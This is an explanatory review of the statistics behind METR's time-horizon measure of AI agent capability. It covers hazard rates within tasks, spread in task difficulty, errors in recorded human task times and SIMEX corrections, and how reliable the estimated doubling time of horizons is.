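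To conclude whether the hazard rises or falls, Zhao also assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on the second release, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI models as human time increases, a pattern that a log-logistic curve cannot reproduce. Zhao tried a version without a fixed curve, but all of its intervals included 1.

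Even if all these assumptions hold, k describes what happens during a task only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data provide no test of this assumption because they include no task at two lengths. Without it, a k above one means only that the difficulty of tasks for an AI model increases faster than the time they take humans.

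The estimates are large enough to cast doubt on the literal reading. For o3, k is about 2.6. At that value, an AI model with a 90% chance of getting through the first hour of a task would have a 53% chance of getting through two hours and a 2% chance of getting through four. The more natural explanation for such a steep drop is that many of METR's tasks are either within an AI model's abilities or beyond them, and that human time is a rough guide to which, though errors that build up could also produce it.

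AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding for Zhao's preprint, although Zhao says he checked the results himself. The negative result is more secure than the estimates of k, which depend on much more. It follows from short proofs, and the example with β = 1 is enough to show that a falling success curve does not imply a falling hazard within tasks.

### Testing the same task at several lengths

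To answer this question, researchers would have to run agents many times on the same task at each of several lengths. They could take an eight-hour task and score the work at checkpoints that a skilled person would reach after one, two, four and eight hours. Suppose 80% of a model's runs are correct at the first checkpoint. A constant hazard predicts 64% at two hours and 41% at four. The figures would be 71% and 60% with k = 0.6, and 41% and 3% with k = 2.

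The comparison has to stay within each task. If researchers pooled all the runs, those on hard tasks would tend to fail at the early checkpoints, leaving mostly easier tasks, and the hazard would again seem to fall. With only the first two checkpoints, it would take roughly 100 runs on one task to tell a constant hazard from k = 0.6, so in practice researchers would need to combine estimates from many tasks.

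Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this kind with a simple artificial task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave AI models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But by step 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without a reasoning stage, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on.

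Sinha and colleagues then replaced the AI models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the models did at step 100. This is evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but not that the hazard rises, because the hazard as defined here counts only runs that have not yet failed. Accuracy at step 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, which is more relevant to the hazard. Models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, so results from models that don't may not carry over to the agents in METR's recent data.

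Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine AI models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant hazard described the decline in success better than a sudden threshold or a straight line. However, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes as a sign of a rising hazard. That average includes steps after the first mistake, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so the average could fall even if the risk of a first mistake stayed constant.

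One of Mittal's tasks, in which an agent has to follow a chain of hidden links, gives more direct evidence. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of chains of eight and 13% of chains of 16. If the hazard were constant, its success rate at eight links would imply 76% at 16. But the data are noisy. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better on chains of 16 links (33%) than on chains of four (7%).

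An overall hazard can also hide different trends in different parts of the work. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the AI model Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time and scored three parts of each answer separately. The model made no errors in its running count of records in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for processing the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step. The hazard for recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

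Part of that rise came from how Serval built the task. Some records repeated an entry from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and those repeats could only appear late. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed repeats no more often in the second half than in the first. It also wrongly reported new records as repeats much more often late in the task, when there were more old records to confuse them with. A rising hazard can therefore mean that later steps are harder, that the agent is getting worse at steps of the same difficulty, or both.

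An experiment with realistic tasks would have to control for this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to lengthen a task, either by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several independent tasks. Joining tasks allows a cleaner test, because researchers can measure each part separately and randomise the order. If an agent succeeds less often on the same part when it comes last, even after getting everything before it right, the agent's hazard is rising for reasons other than the part's difficulty.

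## Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty, and errors in recorded times

METR's success curve treats all tasks with the same human time as equally hard, but the agreement between repeated runs of the same task suggests that their difficulty varies. An AI model may always complete one task that takes a person an hour and always fail another that takes just as long.

Some of that difference is real, because what slows a person down does not always make an AI model fail. Some of it comes from errors in the human times, since a task recorded as taking one hour may really take three. The success curve should include the real differences, because they matter to anyone who gives a model an hour-long task without knowing how hard it is. A good analysis would remove the errors in METR's records, which are only a product of the measurement.

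### Estimating the difficulty of each task

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a fuller version of item response theory. Instead of fitting each AI model separately, as METR does, Moss fitted all the AI models and tasks together and gave each task its own difficulty and its own slope. Because many AI models attempt the same task, their results show whether it is harder than its human time suggests. In this statistical model, a task with human time t has

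difficulty = a + c·ln t + r

where a and c are the same for all tasks. The residual r is the part of a task's difficulty that its length does not explain, and it follows a normal distribution with mean zero. A task with residual r is as hard as an average task with a human time of t·exp(r/c), which Moss calls its equivalent difficulty time. For example, an unusually hard ten-minute task might have an equivalent time of 50 minutes.

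Moss estimates that one standard deviation of r changes the equivalent time by a factor of 4.7. About two thirds of one-hour tasks would then be as hard as tasks of average difficulty that take between 13 minutes and 4.7 hours. A factor of 4.7 is more than two doublings of the time horizon.

The factor of 4.7 covers everything the straight line in ln t misses. Moss took METR's human times as exact, so r includes the errors in them. It also includes any bend in the true relationship, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian later found.

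### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

When the statistical model includes a residual for task difficulty, "80% success on tasks of this length" can mean two things. Moss defines the typical 80% horizon as the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen task of that length.

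Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its success falls with equivalent time along METR's curve with a slope of 1.35. With Moss's spread in difficulty, its success rates are:

| Human time | Task of average difficulty | Average over all tasks of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.6% | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 97% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 87% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 13% | 25% |

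The two columns agree at one hour because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out. The AI model has an 11% chance of completing a task one standard deviation harder than average and an 89% chance of completing one that is one standard deviation easier. At 15 minutes the effects don't cancel out, because the harder task lowers the chance from 87% to 45%, while the easier one raises it only to 98%. In this example, the typical 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the marginal one is 11 minutes.

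These inputs are similar to the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Moss estimated its typical 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes but its marginal 80% horizon at only 0.8 minutes. METR originally published an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and revised it to about 20 minutes in March 2026, when it corrected the regularisation error, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons overstated what AI models could do by roughly a factor of ten.

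Moss attributes the gap between 21.1 and 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26, to the spread in difficulty, but a spread of 4.7 can produce a factor of at most 3.7. The gap would be widest for an AI model that always completed tasks with an equivalent time under one hour and always failed longer ones. Its typical 80% horizon would be one hour. Its marginal 80% horizon would be shorter by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. If success declined more gradually, the factor would be smaller.

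The separate slopes for each task may explain the rest. A task with a very shallow slope stays risky even when it is short, so averaging over such tasks lowers the marginal horizon. An 80% horizon of 48 seconds would still conflict with the results on very short tasks. It implies frequent failures on tasks of up to 30 seconds, but several AI models of the older GPT-4 generation rarely failed METR's software atomic actions. Moss, who uses the best AI models for longer tasks, also thought their marginal horizon of about six minutes was rather short, but was willing to believe it.

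### How much of the spread METR's curve already includes

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied under Moss's post that METR's method comes closer to the marginal horizon than to the typical one. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks, so the fitted success rate at one hour averages over hard and easy one-hour tasks. METR could not have calculated a typical horizon, because it does not estimate how hard a task is for its length.

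An analyst who knew only the human times would see the averages in the right-hand column of the table above. A METR curve with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.82 matches all of them to within about two percentage points. The spread in difficulty has reduced the slope from 1.35 to 0.82, and the curve's 80% horizon is the marginal one, 11 minutes.

Kwa compared METR's and Moss's figures for the newest AI model in Moss's analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical and marginal horizons were about 110 and 5 minutes. Barry made the same argument as Kwa. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR estimates the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure clearly matches either definition.

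Nguyen and Fithian have since provided better evidence. In one of their statistical models, a task's difficulty depends on its human time, a residual shared by its task family and a residual of its own. The size of both residuals can vary with task length. They average over the residuals to get each AI model's success curve, as the marginal definition requires. For the strongest AI models, this curve is nearly the same as the simple logistic curve with one shared slope, so modelling the spread explicitly changes little for the newest AI models, as Kwa and Barry had argued. Most of the improvement in predictions was for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters.

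Barry also built a Bayesian version of the time horizon and, like Moss, calculated marginal horizons. On the original task suite, Barry's 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's figures, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. Barry thought that the choice of data explained part of the increase, since the 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, and that most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

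Barry guessed that the two analyses disagreed because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss's statistical model has one spread for all tasks, so the large errors in estimated times widen the spread for timed tasks as well. Barry handled the two groups separately and defined the horizon for timed tasks only. This definition suits someone who knows how long a task takes, but for someone who can only guess, success will fall more gradually as the guessed length increases, because the guesses contain errors.

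Barry's later measurements of the noise allow a rough check of this explanation. A factor of 4.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.55 in log time, or a variance of 2.4. The error variance is 1.1 for an estimated time (1.05²) and 0.2 for the geometric mean of three successful attempts (0.78²/3). If the total spread is the same in both groups, errors could explain up to 46% of the variance for estimated tasks, but less than 10% for timed ones. Barry's explanation is therefore plausible for the estimated tasks, but even if METR had perfect timings for every task, tasks of the same length would still differ a great deal in difficulty.

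Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's statistical model to account for errors in human times and described the results in a comment on the post. Different people's times on the same task had heavier tails than a log-normal distribution. A Student's t distribution for the logged times predicted held-out times best, followed by the log-normal and then the Weibull. The human times for a few of METR's timed tasks may therefore be much further off than one would expect from Barry's figures. Korenblit also raised the assumed error for estimated times from 0.8 to 1.25 in log time, which changed the results little.

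### Why errors in human times flatten the curve

Suppose the true lengths of a set of tasks are log-normal with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5. Suppose also that every recorded time is an estimate with an independent error of σ = 1.05, the figure Barry found for METR's estimates. Statisticians call this classical error, meaning that the recorded value scatters around the true one.

The longest recorded times will then mostly be too long. A recorded time of 16 hours can belong to a shorter task that someone overestimated or to a longer task that someone underestimated. Tasks of eight hours are more common in this set than tasks of 32 hours, so overestimates are more common too. For log-normal lengths, the centre of the true log times for a given recorded time is closer to the overall centre by the factor

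true variance / (true variance + error variance)

which Zhao also uses for errors in METR's human times. Here it is 2.25/(2.25 + 1.10), or 0.67. Among tasks with a recorded time of 16 hours, the median true length is exp(0.67 × ln 16), or 6.4 hours. Among tasks recorded at 4 minutes, it is about 10 minutes.

The same shrinkage affects the success curve. If an AI model really has a four-hour horizon, it succeeds half the time on tasks recorded at 7.9 hours, because the median true length of those tasks is four hours. For three AI models with a true slope of 1, the errors have these effects:

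| True 50% horizon | 50% horizon with recorded times | True 80% horizon | 80% horizon with recorded times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 hour | 44 minutes |

Errors in recorded times make the strong AI model's 50% horizon too long and the weak one's too short. They also make all three 80% horizons too short. The regularisation error had similar effects.

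The problem is smaller than in this example for most of METR's suite. With three successful attempts per task, the shrinkage factor would be 0.92, and a four-hour horizon would appear as 4.5 hours. But METR relied on estimates for nearly all of its longest tasks, and those tasks determine the horizons of the newest AI models.

Errors in human times cannot explain every shallow curve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports a slope of 0.27 for AI performance on tasks from many occupations, compared with 1.08 in METR's data. To test whether errors in task durations could explain the difference, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope and added increasing amounts of simulated noise to the durations. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. Barry's figure for METR's estimates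 corresponds to a median error of a factor of 2. The shallow slope in their data therefore probably means that human time is a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work.

### Capping the longest times

The simplest correction that Barry tried for METR was to replace every human time above eight hours with eight hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons.

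Barry regards eight hours as a conservative cap, because there is good reason to think that several of the tasks really take at least that long. But the cap doesn't change a recorded time of six hours for a task that really takes two, so it may correct too little. Any reduction in task times also shortens horizons somewhat, even if the original times were correct.

Some AI models still had 50% horizons above eight hours after the cap. Barry takes this as a sign that a few wildly overestimated tasks did not cause the longest horizons. However, a horizon above the cap is an extrapolation, because no task in the capped data is that long.

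### Adding noise in order to remove it

The errors in METR's human times cannot be removed, but simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) can estimate what a result would be without them. It adds more error to the times, measures how the result changes as the error grows, and extends that trend back to zero error. Cook and Stefanski introduced the method in 1992, and Stefanski and Cook's *Simulation-Extrapolation* (1993) gave it theoretical support.

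METR's research note applies it to time horizons as follows:

1. Set the size of the existing errors. In log time, Barry used a variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful human attempts and 1.05² for an estimated task. The software atomic actions got no error, because METR timed them differently and they hardly affect the result.
2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, as a multiple of the existing variance. With λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the error already there. Since the variances of independent errors add up, the total is 1 + λ times the original.
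3. Multiply each human time by a random factor with that extra variance, then fit the success curve again. Barry made 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
4. Fit a trend to the resulting horizons. Barry used horizon(λ) = horizon(0) · exp(gλ), where g measures how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases.
5. Set λ to −1, where the total error variance would be zero. The corrected horizon is horizon(0) · exp(−g).

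In the example with a true horizon of four hours, the recorded times give 7.9 hours. Adding the same amount of noise again raises this to 15.6 hours, a factor of 1.97. SIMEX then divides 7.9 by 1.97 and recovers the true four hours exactly. The result is exact because the errors are classical, their size is known and the true lengths are log-normal. Real data may not meet these conditions, and SIMEX's last step can't be checked against data because no dataset has negative noise.

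For Claude Opus 4.6, SIMEX reduced the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, or by 36%. Barry repeated the calculation with other success curves and with only the private tasks:

| Curve | Corrected 50% horizon | Change due to correction | Corrected 80% horizon | Corrected 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope (METR's method) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | 5 h 20 min |
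| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all AI models | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | 5 h 36 min |

The correction lowers the 50% horizons from these four curves from a range of 8.4 to 12.0 hours to a range of 6.8 to 7.9 hours. The shared-slope curve hardly changes, which suggests that noise lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon mainly by flattening its individual slope.

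The correction is very uncertain. On the fitted trend, doubling the error variance lengthens Opus 4.6's horizon by 57%, but the 95% range across individual simulated datasets ran from no change to a 150% increase. Dividing the original 12-hour horizon by factors between 1 and 2.5 gives between 12 and 4.8 hours. Barry therefore puts the likely reduction for the best AI models at around 30%, but cannot rule out any value from 0% to 60%. One of the smoothing methods failed for the 50% horizon because, with extra noise, its curve sometimes never fell to 50%.

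For AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon. It lengthened 80% horizons more consistently, and Barry suggests that they should perhaps be about 20% longer, with anything from 0% to 50% possible. If a long task's recorded time is too short, an AI model's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task, which lowers the 80% horizon.

### When true times scatter around the recorded ones

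SIMEX overcorrects if the errors are Berkson errors, in which the true values scatter around the recorded one. These errors occur when someone assigns the same value to a group of things that differ. If the tasks in a set take eight hours on average and an analyst records eight hours for each, the recorded time is right on average but wrong for most of the tasks.

Predictions have the same property. *Berkson Error* (Arslan, 2026) gives examples from psychology, such as hormone levels that researchers predict from the day of a woman's menstrual cycle. A good prediction leaves out the variation it cannot explain, so predicted values are less spread out than true ones, whereas classical error makes recorded values more spread out.

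Under Berkson error, even a task with a long recorded time, such as 16 hours, is as likely to take longer than recorded as to take less time, so the 50% horizon is correct. The 80% horizon is still too short, for the same reason that the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one. With σ = 1.05, a slope of 1 and a four-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 45 minutes instead of an hour.

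But SIMEX corrects the 50% horizon anyway. The noise that an analyst adds in step 3 is always classical, so it lengthens a strong AI model's horizon whatever the original errors were like. Suppose the recorded times and the AI model's 7.9-hour horizon are the same as in the earlier example, but the errors are Berkson errors. Adding noise again raises the horizon to 15.6 hours, and SIMEX again returns four hours, although the correct answer is now 7.9 hours.

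Zhao makes this point about the estimates of how failure risk changes during a task. In Zhao's example, SIMEX over-corrects 1/k by 5.5% if the Berkson errors are as large as those in a single timed attempt, and by 9.9% if they are as large as those in an estimated time. With METR's second data release, SIMEX lowers the median 1/k for frontier AI models from 0.52 to 0.43. The lower value would be stronger evidence of a rising hazard if the errors were classical, but an over-correction if they were Berkson errors.

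METR's human times probably contain both classical and Berkson error. When several people complete a task, their times scatter around its true length, which is classical error. METR assigned eight hours to all RE-Bench tasks, and the error this introduces is closer to Berkson error, provided that eight hours is about right on average. Estimated times could have either kind of error. An estimator who misjudges a task by a random factor makes a classical error, while one who predicts its length from the timings of similar tasks, as METR sometimes did, makes an error closer to Berkson error. Since most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, the 36% reduction for Opus 4.6 could be considerably too large.

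The tasks that Barry used to measure the errors in estimates have both an estimate and later timings, so they could help show whether the errors are Berkson or classical. An analyst could plot the log timings against the log estimates and measure the slope. It would be about one with Berkson error and lower with classical error, such as 0.67 in the example above. The answer might not hold for tasks that nobody has completed, and the same is true of Barry's figure for the size of the errors.

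## The doubling time as a summary of progress

The doubling time summarises the horizons of successive AI models as a single rate of progress. If errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans change every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, so it can be more reliable than the horizons themselves. But it depends on which years and tasks the analyst includes, and METR's own figures range from 89 to 197 days.

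### Fitting the trend line

METR takes the frontier AI models, here meaning those with the longest measured horizon when they came out, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = A + b · d

Here d is the release date in days, A sets the level of the line, and b is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 0.00765 doublings per day gives 131 days. Because the fit uses logarithms, an AI model with twice the predicted horizon is as far from the line as one with half the predicted horizon.

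In January 2026, METR published these doubling times, with confidence intervals for three of them:

| AI models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

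METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196.5 days uses their old horizons.

The new suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had also changed the software that runs the tasks, but this had little effect. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

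The new figure of 130.8 days lies just inside the old interval. That interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely different set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so a change this large is more surprising than the interval suggests.

### What a single rate leaves out

METR's horizons for individual AI models on the new suite show how uneven the growth behind the 131 days was:

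| From | To | Days between releases | Horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 237 | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes | Almost no growth |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 476 | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 273 | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 |

On these figures, the horizon did not grow for eight months and then doubled about every 115 days, so the 131-day doubling time describes neither period. The trend since 2024 is even steeper because it starts from a low point. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes on the new suite. Starting from 5 minutes, the horizon doubled six times in the 560 days to the release of Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days.

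These comparisons between pairs of models are rough. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the horizon was 32 minutes and the estimates for the other models are correct, the doubling time fell from 151 days before its release to 82 days afterwards. If the horizon was 106 minutes, the doubling time rose from 98 days to 171. The data are therefore compatible with progress either speeding up or slowing down in 2025.

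Rates for single years have the same problem. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time on the original suite was around 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By January 2026, METR's fit to the same suite gave 109 days for the whole period since 2024, shorter than either yearly figure. New AI models, including Opus 4.5, had come out in the meantime. A line fitted across two years can also be steeper than the line within each year if horizons jumped between the two years.

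Fitting a straight line assumes that the rate is constant. METR defends this choice by citing its original paper, in which an exponential fitted the horizons of AI models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. It rejects a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. This is good evidence against linear growth but much weaker evidence against a gradual change in the doubling time. Moss concluded in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the data are not enough to determine which trajectory growth is following.

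### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

If the recorded time of every task is the true time multiplied by the same constant c, every horizon is c times too long and its logarithm is too high by log₂ c. This moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time is still right. The choice between arithmetic and geometric means has roughly this effect. So does timing contractors instead of people who know the code, if the contractors are slower by the same factor on every task.

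Horizons that differ by a constant factor have the same doubling time. If the fitted success curves of all AI models have the same slope against log task duration, 80% horizons are a fixed fraction of 50% horizons, so both double at the same rate. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, even though horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

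The doubling time changes if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose that

r = c · t^a

With a = 1.15, a task that is really 16 times as long as another has a recorded time 24 times as long. An AI model with a true horizon h gets a recorded horizon of c · h^a, and

log₂(c · h^a) = log₂ c + a · log₂ h

The measured trend is a times as steep as the true one, so the true doubling time is a times the measured one:

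| a | True doubling time if the measured one is 131 days | True growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if the measured growth is 91 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 118 days | 151 times |
| 1 | 131 days | 91 times |
| 1.15 | 151 days | 51 times |
| 1.3 | 170 days | 32 times |

In METR's note on common misreadings, Kwa argues that even errors of this type would not affect the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. A calculation supports this for the long-run trend. If the recorded times of the longest tasks are too long by a factor of two relative to those of the shortest, the true range is 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is 8% longer than the measured one. But the rise from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, from 5 minutes to 5 hours, is only six doublings. If the same twofold error builds up over that range, five of those doublings are real, and the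 true doubling time is 20% longer.

The error could also affect only the long tasks. METR credits Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a systematic error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Suppose that the true doubling time was 150 days throughout, and that recorded times were accurate for tasks of up to one hour but equalled t^1.3 for longer tasks, where t is the true time in hours. METR would record a four-hour task as 6.1 hours and an eight-hour task as 15 hours. The measured doubling time would drop to 115 days once horizons passed one hour, as they did in early 2025, although the rate of progress had not changed.

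Errors of that size are common in METR's estimates for single tasks, but they could produce a false acceleration only if most of them went in the same direction. Few of the longest tasks have been timed, so METR has little data to rule this out.

Random errors in human times also tend to make the measured doubling time too short, because they lengthen the horizons of strong AI models and shorten those of weak ones. Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the times had minimal impact on METR's results. The effect may have grown since then, because the newest models' horizons depend more on tasks with estimated times. The SIMEX correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, which would remove 0.64 of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4 and lengthen the doubling time by about 9%.

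Mistakes in fitting the success curve can have a similar effect. METR (2026) reports that correcting the regularisation error reduced recent AI models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Reducing Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would lengthen the doubling time between them by 5%. METR published its January doubling times before this correction.

### Carrying uncertain human times through to the trend

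METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times. An analyst can include it by drawing a plausible human time for every task, refitting all the success curves, fitting a new trend line to the resulting horizons, and repeating this many times. The draws should vary more for a task with one successful attempt than for a task with four, and most for a task that nobody completed.

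ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty from human times to horizons and from horizons to doubling times, and also tried different treatments of the human data. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable:

- Their confidence intervals widened by 14% when the analysis included uncertainty in human times.
- A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
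- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

The derivations above explain most of this pattern. Independent errors partly average out over more than 200 tasks. An error that multiplies every task's duration by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor. This changes the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon, but not the doubling time. Failed attempts could affect AI models' horizons unequally, but even if they raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.5's by 47%, the difference would be 0.2 doublings out of 6.5, or 3%.

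More capable people may have attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. Their times would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, so a would be below one and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 122. This would partly offset any overestimates of how long the long tasks take. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. AI wrote practically all the analysis code, which is public.

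### The gap between one and four hours

Critics of the trend have pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and the frontier horizon was in that range for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of the six tasks of two to four hours. Its horizon of just under an hour therefore depended heavily on a handful of tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. If an AI company happened to train a model on similar problems, one or two extra successes could raise the model's horizon a lot.

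Kwa accepts that individual horizons are imprecise and that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours is becoming a problem. He argues, however, that the trend covers several orders of magnitude, so errors in single horizons have little effect on its slope. He says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

How well this reply works depends on the length of the window. The following table takes three seconds for GPT-2 and five minutes for GPT-4o and draws a line from each older AI model to Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the doubling time if METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is right, and if the true horizon is half or double that figure:

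| Starting point | Doublings up to Opus 4.5 | Half | As measured | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 12.6 | 213 days | 196 days | 181 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.5 | 179 days | 151 days | 131 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 6.0 | 112 days | 93 days | 80 days |

A twofold error in a model's time horizon is realistic, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the new suite runs from 170 to 729 minutes. An error of that size changes the doubling time since 2019 by less than 10%, but changes the doubling time since GPT-4o by up to 20%. A regression is less sensitive to the error because it also uses the AI models between the first and last.

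GPT-2's horizon affects the estimated doubling time more than Kwa's remark suggests. If that horizon is half a second instead of three seconds, the line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 163 days instead of 196. Either figure is consistent with the conclusion that horizons have doubled in months rather than years. The reply is least convincing for the claim that progress has recently accelerated to a doubling every 89 days, because that claim relies on a short period and on the part of the suite with few tasks.

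### Equal ratios of human time that are not equal steps in difficulty

Even with perfect human times, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one might take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's success curve assumes that both steps are equally large, since each multiplies the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

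ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, β is a slope that all AI models share, and f converts human time t into difficulty. For f, they used a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The curve never falls, so a longer task never counts as easier. They set f equal to log₂ t for the shortest and longest tasks, because otherwise stretching f and shrinking β by the same factor would give identical predictions.

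All 26 AI models share this one function. Barry had tried separate splines for each AI model, and they predicted no better than a straight line with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted the fuller statistical model described in the previous section, which lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It includes a parameter for how closely repeated runs of a task agree, so that eight runs of one task do not count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

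They then divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their statistical models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. For most individual AI models, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, so the evidence for the spline depends on the pooled results. For some AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new 50% horizon lies outside METR's original 95% interval.

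The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The flat stretch may be partly due to the time people spend reading the instructions for short tasks, which adds minutes without making the problem harder.

The effect on the meaning of a horizon can be large. Suppose that f rises only a fifth as steeply between 2 and 30 minutes as elsewhere, and that the shared slope outside this stretch is 0.84, as in the earlier example. Three AI models with horizons ten times apart would then have these success rates:

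| 50% horizon | 1-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 5 hours | 95% | 79% | 40% |

The first tenfold increase in time horizon raises success on one-hour tasks by 8 percentage points, and the next by 43. The two increases look the same on METR's plot because each is 3.3 doublings. In their own fit, Nguyen and Fithian find that an AI model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ much less, at every task length, than other steps of similar size on the plot would suggest.

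The flat stretch matters for the doubling time because frontier AI models passed through it in 2023 and 2024. By METR's figures, 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were below 30 minutes. If f is right, an AI model could cross that range with a modest gain in ability, and a fast doubling time there would not imply equally fast progress on longer tasks.

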